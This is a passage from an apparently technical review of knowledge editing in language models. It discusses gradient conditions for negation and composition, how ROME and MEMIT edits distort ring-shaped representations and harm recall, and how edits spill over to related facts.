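Raising the score of "Anna's husband is David" should lower the score of "Anna's husband is not David" by the same amount. If this has to hold for every Δ, the gradients must be exact opposites:

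g(not q) = −g(q)

The score of "David's wife is Anna", called the converse, should rise by the same amount, so

g(converse of q) = g(q)

Facts that have nothing to do with each other also need linearly independent gradients, or an editor couldn't change one without affecting others.

Chang and colleagues prove that under these conditions, every gradient is a sum of products, each with one factor for the pair of people and one for the relation. Negation flips the sign of the relation factor. Taking the converse swaps the two people and replaces "husband" with "wife". This either leaves both factors in a product unchanged or flips the sign of both, so the product stays the same, since (−u)(−v) = uv. A model could have this structure, so negation and converse are compatible.

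Composition is where the conflict arises. In a world where a mother's husband is always the father, a model can infer Emma's father by combining "Emma's mother is Anna" with "Anna's husband is David". When only one person can be the link, this amounts to joining two statements with "and". The argument then runs as follows:

1. The gradient of "p and q" must depend only on the gradients of p and q. Call the rule that combines them F.
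2. A small update acts on statements only through their gradients. If some combination of gradients adds up to zero, it must still do so after each statement is joined to the same further statement. This makes F bilinear, so flipping the sign of one input flips the sign of the output.
3. "p and p" means the same as p. If g is the gradient of p, then F(g, g) = g.
4. The same is true of "not p", whose gradient is −g, so F(−g, −g) = −g.
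5. Because F is bilinear, the two minus signs cancel, and F(−g, −g) = F(g, g) = g.
6. Therefore g = −g, which is possible only if g is zero.

If a fact's gradient is zero, no small update can change it to first order, so a model that met all these conditions couldn't learn anything this way. Loosening the condition on negation slightly doesn't solve this problem. If F can't lengthen the vectors it combines, the gradient of "not p" must differ from −g by at least 56% of g's length.

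This result doesn't conflict with that of Kim and colleagues, because "bilinear" here describes a rule for combining gradients, whereas they found bilinear structure in hidden states. Their edits did change a composed fact, namely who the children's father was. The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every direction in which the weights could move, but a well-chosen direction, or many steps with the gradients changing along the way, could still produce the right result. Step 2 is also a strong requirement, and a non-linear network might combine facts in ways that the facts' gradients don't determine.

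Large models don't even meet the condition for negation. Chang and colleagues compared the gradient of each of 410 facts with the gradient of its negation, with respect to the weights in the last block and the output layer. The average cosine should be −1, but it was 0.85 in Qwen3-4B, 0.86 in Qwen3-30B and 0.62 in OLMo-3-7B. A small update that makes "The capital of France is Paris" more likely will therefore tend to make "The capital of France is not Paris" more likely too. This could help explain why the edited models tested by Liu and colleagues also gave the new answer to negated questions.

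The first-order approximation worked well for small steps in Qwen3-4B. With a step size of 0.01, the actual changes were about 89% of the predicted ones, but with a step size of 0.1 they were only 21%. The proof may therefore have little bearing on edits that change the weights a lot.

### Breaking a ring

An edit can also damage the structure that lets a model infer related facts. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) placed 2,048 invented entities in three separate circular orders. The relations were steps of one to four places in either direction around a circle. A two-layer model trained on random walks through these facts recalled 94–99% of them and correctly answered 79–94% of questions that combined two relations in a way it hadn't seen. When the researchers plotted the model's hidden states for one relation, the entities formed a ring.

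They then used ROME and other methods to insert false facts, moving an answer between one and four places along the circle. To measure how much an edit distorted the ring, they calculated the distance between every pair of entities before and after it:

distortion = size of (new distances − old distances) / size of old distances

The table shows the average results for the circle that contained the edited fact. Changes in recall are in percentage points.

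| Places the answer moved | ROME: distortion | ROME: change in recall | MEMIT: distortion | MEMIT: change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | −1.5 | 1.9 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 21.9 | −67.0 | 8.6 | −58.0 |
| 3 | 26.2 | −77.1 | 9.3 | −67.0 |
| 4 | 27.9 | −77.9 | 8.8 | −68.7 |

After ROME edits, recall fell by similar amounts on the other two circles, although those facts had no logical connection to the edit. Even using ROME to correct facts that the model had learned wrongly lowered recall by about 22 points on average. In those tests, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905). Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering and propose that it explains why editing harms a model's other abilities.

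The link between distortion and damage is strong within one method but not across methods. In the larger edits, MEMIT distorted the ring only about a third as much as ROME, yet recall fell nearly as far. Nishi and colleagues treat the distance of the edit as an approximate way to manipulate the geometry. But moving an answer further may also require a larger change to the weights, which could distort the ring and independently damage recall.

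These results seem to contradict those of Kim and colleagues, whose successful models had a well-organised structure that helped edits spread correctly. One difference is that there is no obvious way to make the other facts about a circle consistent with a false one. If the entity after 1 is now 3 instead of 2, it is unclear where 2 should go. The editing methods also differ, so we can't tell whether the structure of the families would have stayed intact after editing with ROME.

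Nishi and colleagues found similar distortion in pretrained models. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the representations of the months form a ring. The researchers used MEMIT to make 36 edits to facts such as which month comes eight months after January, replacing the correct answer with a month one, two or three months too early. Larger errors distorted the ring more and lowered the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a general reasoning benchmark. The ring also broke up in Mamba 2.8B, which has a different architecture.

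The evidence is thinner for facts about places. One study used ROME in GPT-2 XL to move each of 25 European cities to another country, either the one closest to the city's own country in the model's hidden states or the one furthest away. Moves to the furthest country caused about 15% more distortion on average than moves to the closest. The study didn't report whether these edits changed related facts correctly.

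### Spillover in pretrained models

Most research on pretrained models is about which other facts an edit will disturb. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* found that an edit tends to affect facts whose gradients are similar to those of the edited fact, even when the two facts are unrelated or contradict each other. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) predicted these effects better using the cosine similarity between the two facts' subject representations before the edit. Across three models and five editing methods, cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.70–0.92 with how much the second fact's output changed, compared with 0.31–0.69 for gradient similarity. They chose pairs to cover a wide range of disturbance, which tends to raise correlations.

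A large change isn't necessarily correct. If David's representation resembles Ben's, an edit about Ben may disturb facts about David that should have stayed the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) distinguishes correct changes from unwanted ones. For most of the five editing methods it tested, related facts followed an edit more often if pretraining had linked them in the weights. Similarity between their keys in the edited layer helped only up to a point. When the keys were very similar but the facts needed different new answers, fewer facts changed correctly. These findings are also only correlations.

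### Does a high LRE score predict propagation?

None of these studies compared LRE scores for relations in a large pretrained model with how well edits to those relations carried over. The closest evidence is a breakdown by relation in an appendix by Kim and colleagues. A few of their models with the reversal curse had high LRE accuracy for certain relations in the middle and late layers, while the models without the curse did not. In these small models, a good LRE was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for edits to carry over.

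The ring experiments may be another example. In Paccanaro and Hinton's work on arithmetic, the digits also lie on a circle and each relation is a rotation, which is a linear map. If the models of Nishi and colleagues represented steps around the circle the same way, their relations were linear and an edit could still badly damage them. Nishi and colleagues didn't fit linear maps, so this is only a possibility.

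The form of the structure seems to matter. A bilinear matrix can tie a fact to its reverse, while an LRE describes only one direction. But the evidence that bilinear structure makes edits consistent comes from one set of small models trained on tidy families with eight relations. Kim and colleagues think it unlikely that a large model stores all its knowledge in a single form, and they haven't tested whether any pretrained model uses the bilinear form.
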